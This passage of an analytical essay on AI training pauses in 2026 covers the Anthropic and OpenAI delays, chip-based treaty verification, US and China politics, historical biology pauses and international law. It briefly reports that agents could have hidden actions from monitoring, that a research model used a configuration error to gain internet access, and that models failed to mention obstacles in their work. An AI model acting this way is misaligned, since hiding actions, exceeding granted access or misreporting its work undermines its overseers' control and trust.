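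In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that if humans want to stay in charge, "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause".

The clearest case of matching came in September, when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. Outside access can be useful. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But a company can admit evaluators and keep training, so OpenAI gave up much less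 by matching this promise than it would have by matching a pause.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before that halt, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October.

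OpenAI released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fifty days later. It was the company's first publicly released model rated "High" for self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates the model speeds up AI research as much as giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer would. OpenAI also admitted that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. So shelving the earlier model kept a badly behaved system away from customers for a while, but OpenAI kept competing to build advanced AI.

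Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, was different because no accident prompted it. The company put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits that they will make up for part of the delay.

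WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports him saying that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The article also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

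### A delay that outsiders can't check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. Nobody else saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The newsletter makes a similar complaint about the company's 14-day wait before using new models in research. Safety research is exempt, and the essay doesn't mention anyone checking which jobs used the model during the wait.

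A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished training a set of models and would have used its computing power to refine them next anyway. If so, the "delay" might be a normal part of its schedule. Another commenter replies that if Amodei was publicly lying, an employee would probably expose him. The risk of exposure gives some protection against a false claim but less against an exaggerated one, because even employees may disagree about when training would otherwise have begun.

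The best evidence that Anthropic really delayed a model is the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic listed among the risks to its business that it had recently chosen to delay a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches believes there was a delay because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. It also complains that the delay was disclosed to investors as a risk in October and then presented as an example of leadership in November.

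The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. The rise is hard to interpret because a major stock index was adding the company that day, and funds that follow the index had to buy. But it does suggest that shareholders didn't expect the six-week delay to do much damage. If a delay does a company little damage, accepting it is weaker evidence that the company would accept a long one.

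### What rivals did meanwhile

OpenAI responded within hours, proposing shared limits but no new delay of its own. It wants common standards so that cautious companies aren't left "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say who would check that companies followed the standards.

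November was otherwise a busy month for model releases. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which is based on the companies' own announcements, lists three new Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba on the 16th, and two models from OpenAI on the 17th. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th.

These releases don't prove that rivals refused to match the delay, because a training delay may not show in products for months. A company that postponed its next training run in November could still sell models it had trained in the summer, as Anthropic did. Most of the month's releases also came before Amodei's essay, though after the prospectus.

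Some people think a more serious pause would get a stronger response. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter guesses that Elon Musk might cooperate if somebody committed to pausing, since he has often called superintelligence very dangerous. Nobody tested that guess in 2026. The pauses were short or partial, and companies usually announced them after they had begun, so rivals had little chance to join.

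The companies face the same difficulty as their critics because they can't see one another's training schedules. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In the example with two developers, a 40% risk would make both want to stop together, but each would need to be at least 60% sure that the other would stop, and a blog post may not make them that sure.

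## Whether a joint slowdown can be reached, and what enforcing it would cost

A treaty with inspectors could assure AI companies of one another's restraint, which blog posts can't do. But Amodei calls a pause infeasible. If he is right, such an agreement can't exist, so nobody does wrong by failing to keep one.

If an agreement to slow down is impossible, whether that excuses anyone depends on the reason. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, from soft ones, such as institutions and habits, which people can change over time. If a village has no fire engine, nobody has a duty to drive one to a burning house on the night of a fire. But if the council refused every year to buy one because it wanted to save money, it is to blame for not having one. Most obstacles to an AI treaty are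 soft, such as two governments each refusing to stop because the other refuses.

The duty to try for a joint slowdown can be strong even if success is unlikely. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% without an agreement and 5% with one. An effort that makes an agreement one percentage point more likely then lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 12 million lives on average. Nobody can measure such a small change in the odds of a treaty, and a clumsy effort might make one less likely. But someone who thinks the risk is that high can't dismiss the effort just because it will probably fail.

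Governments bear most of the duty, because only they can sign a treaty, admit inspectors and punish cheating. Companies can stop lobbying against the limits they say are needed, tell legislators publicly which binding limits they would accept, and build data centres that inspectors could monitor. They can also try out methods that a law could later require, which is partly why Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research. Researchers can develop the monitoring tools and publish evidence of danger that a suspicious foreign government could check for itself.

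### How long one country could slow down alone

A joint slowdown would matter less if the United States were far enough ahead to slow down safely by itself. Scher and colleagues put its lead over China at around six months. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But a country that far behind in chips can still be only months behind in models, because its developers can buy foreign chips or rent computing power abroad.

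The length of the lead limits the total delay, however the leading country chooses to use it. Suppose a country is *L* years ahead and works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after

*L*/(1 − *s*) years

If the United States leads China by one year, it could stop for a year or work at half speed for two before China catches up. Either way, it delays its own progress by one year. Lifland thinks researchers need many years.

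The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers rely on copying American methods, they would also slow down, and the lead would last longer. Stricter limits on chip sales could also extend it. But a partial slowdown may delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than it lasts. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, with other research continuing, would postpone them by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

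### Checking that other countries have stopped

Each side would want proof that the other wasn't training a powerful model in secret, because a country can sign a treaty and still break it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme.

AI is easier to monitor than germs in one respect, because training a frontier model requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues would therefore base verification on the chips.

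| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What existed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the existing chips are | Sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and surprise inspections | Partial records held by companies and governments |
| Where new chips go | Tracking from the factory | US export licences; a bill in Congress to track chips sold abroad |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors with physical access, and later tamper-resistant devices on the chips | No international inspections; the devices still need development |
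| Whether banned research continues | Interviews and whistleblowers | Evaluators inside some companies, by the companies' own choice |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows the equivalent of only 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings because so few would take a long time to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years. But a government that hid 1,600 chips in a hundred separate rooms and found a way to link them could reach the limit in about a week.

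Inspectors also have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one, which the agreement would allow. They have to do this before training ends, because a finished model's weights fit on a few hard drives and anyone who has them can make copies. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can weigh uranium years after a factory has enriched it.

Verification may get harder with time. Bessent says China is buying few of the American chips it is allowed to because it is trying to build its own supply. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to track a second chip industry, largely under Beijing's control. American export limits probably help preserve the lead that makes a short slowdown possible, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip factories, which would make a long slowdown harder to verify.

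### Where governments stood in December 2026

President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk had asked for one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, his reason was that whoever wins with AI wins. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, his allies called the companies' fears overblown or self-serving, and major safety laws or global cooperation seemed unlikely before a major incident. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had evidently not been enough to prompt either.

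On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page document in which the companies promise to monitor their models and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they also promise outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, and nothing in it limits how fast a company can train new models. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

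In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four aims, none of which would limit development: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

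After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent also said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could honour it and still race to build superintelligence.

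Public statements by the Chinese and American leaders leave a little more room for a joint slowdown. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had urged Trump to work with him to keep AI "under human control". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports Trump as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Stopping frontier development would almost certainly destroy that much stock market value, at least for a while.

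The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions of the bill went to committees and neither became law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress.

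Democrats then won sweeping victories in the November elections, which made some kind of safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The proposals with the best chance of passing soon are narrower. Legislators were negotiating to add chip-tracking and export rules to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of 2026. Supporters want the rules mainly to keep chips from China, but records of where the chips go would also help check compliance with a treaty.

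A binding international halt could not be achieved in December 2026, mainly because of political obstacles but also because some of the engineering was unfinished. Governments that had not yet tried to negotiate a slowdown had little basis for saying that one was impossible.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice paused dangerous work. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and giving them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

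The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions that matched the risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. Scientists still held off on a few of the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

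The US government began the other pause in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious, and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. In 2011 two research teams had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, and earlier in 2014 several federal laboratories had accidents with dangerous germs. The pause halted about 20 projects, though officials later let roughly half of them continue, and it never bound laboratories that didn't depend on American money. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing each risky proposal before paying for it.

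Both cases show that researchers will sometimes stop before anyone has died, but not that AI companies would. A biologist who waited seven months might lose a prize or a publication, but hardly anyone had a business to lose, since the first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, opened only in 1976. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists in 1975 could speak freely because most worked for public institutions, and that many now worked for companies that put commerce first. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes a similar point about AI, which it describes as a gold rush. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in the biggest such sale in history, and its new shareholders expect it to grow.

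National rivalry also matters more for AI than it did for gene splicing in 1975, when no president was saying that whoever won at it would win everything. The US government could stop virus research by withholding grants, but it can't stop frontier AI this way because investors and customers pay for it. The closest substitute is restricting the supply of chips, which is why so many plans for a slowdown begin there.

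Both pauses ended when people agreed on precautions, which is encouraging for those who want an AI pause to end the same way. But the scientists at Asilomar already knew how to weaken bacteria, and nobody yet knows an equivalent precaution for superintelligence. An AI pause that ends only when people agree on precautions could therefore last far longer than seven months or three years.

### The harm that enforcement could do

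Even if governments could enforce a slowdown, doing so might require so much intrusion and force that they shouldn't. Surveillance of chips is a fairly weak worry, since hardly anyone has more than 16 H100s at home. Surveillance of research is a much stronger one, because officials enforcing the draft agreement's research ban would question scientists about their ideas and encourage them to report colleagues.

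A long halt would make this hard to avoid. Suppose the computing power needed to build a given model halves every year as methods improve. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² after seven years, which is too few for the draft agreement to require any monitoring. Governments would then have to inspect smaller and smaller computers, or prevent scientists from improving the methods. A halt of two or three years would need far less of either. Supporters of a long halt can reply that governments already restrict research on nuclear weapons without becoming police states. But nuclear research overlaps with less ordinary work, while an idea for training AI with less computing power might come from any computer science department.

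Enforcement could also mean coercing countries that never agreed to the rules. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions and visa bans, and would have the coalition disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike.

A country has duties to its neighbours even if it hasn't signed a treaty. If it is about to poison a shared river, the people downstream may stop it, and the same reasoning applies to superintelligence because it could endanger everyone. The surer people are of the danger, the more force they can justify. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that death is nearly certain could accept a small war to prevent it, but bombing a country based on a disputed 10% estimate is much harder to defend. Attacking a nuclear power could also cause a catastrophe.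 Scher and colleagues hope to rely mainly on incentives, such as security and access to AI infrastructure. Their proposed agreement would at least bind the strongest countries too, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their weapons. But the United States and China would run it, and all other countries would have to trust them.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a related objection to Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official with that power could use it to punish a company that criticised the president, or exempt a secret military project.

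Amodei partly answers this by calling for the government to follow a well-defined administrative process when it blocks a model, so that its decisions aren't arbitrary or secretive. Courts could review those decisions. Lifland expects many huge problems with giving the government this power but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits. The power to build superintelligence is also easier to abuse than the power to block it, and without rules a few companies might end up with the power to build it. Scher and colleagues think racing would create more openings for authoritarian rule than a halt would, since a government could use advanced AI for surveillance and propaganda. This is plausible, though they don't estimate either risk.

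Le Pogam also thinks regulating companies that can afford large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A $20 million audit, for example, would take 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of a new rival with $100 million.

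This is a good reason to distrust some rules more than others. An expensive licence protects the companies that already have one. A cap on everyone's computing power hurts the biggest companies most, and so does a required wait before using a new model in research. Exempting small models would spare most new companies, though not those trying to catch up with the leaders. Even a fair freeze would favour today's leaders in one way, because they could keep selling the best models while nobody was allowed to train better ones. Legislators could reduce this advantage by taxing the extra profits or by requiring the leaders to let other companies use their models on fair terms.

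The companies' interest in the rules is a reason for legislators to check the details carefully, but it doesn't make the rules wrong, just as Jensen Huang's interest didn't make him wrong. Le Pogam has an interest too, since cheaper and better models would help his business.

### Whether international law already requires regulation

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states don't need a new treaty to have a duty to regulate. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that when an activity could do serious and irreversible harm, governments shouldn't wait for full scientific certainty before acting. The argument runs:

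1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it now covers threats to humanity's existence.
2. Human rights law requires states to protect people's lives as well as not to kill them.
3. AI might cause human extinction, although nobody knows how likely this is.
4. Therefore states already have a legal duty to regulate AI in order to reduce that risk.

Lawyers could challenge the first premise. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers environmental damage and is limited to "cost-effective measures". International courts have been reluctant to say that the principle binds every state as general law, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal scope is still disputed.

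The right to life is a firmer basis. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those created by private companies or individuals. The heads of the leading AI companies have publicly warned of extinction, so governments would find it hard to claim that the threat was unforeseeable.

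But the United States has long denied that the treaty protects people outside its territory, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. A lawyer could reply that the right to life binds every state under customary international law. Even so, a farmer in Malawi suing either government over AI would have trouble finding a court that could hear his case.

Even if all the premises are true, the duty may not require much. A state usually meets a duty to protect people by taking reasonable care, and governments can disagree about what is reasonable. Trump could say that the White House accord is his precaution. That would be a weak defence, because the accord depends on promises that companies may break without legal penalty, and some of the people making those promises say the danger is serious. But the same law wouldn't oblige him to accept Häggström's standard or a ban on superintelligence.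 At most, it would require governments to adopt some binding precautions and to cooperate seriously, since no government can protect its people from a model trained abroad.
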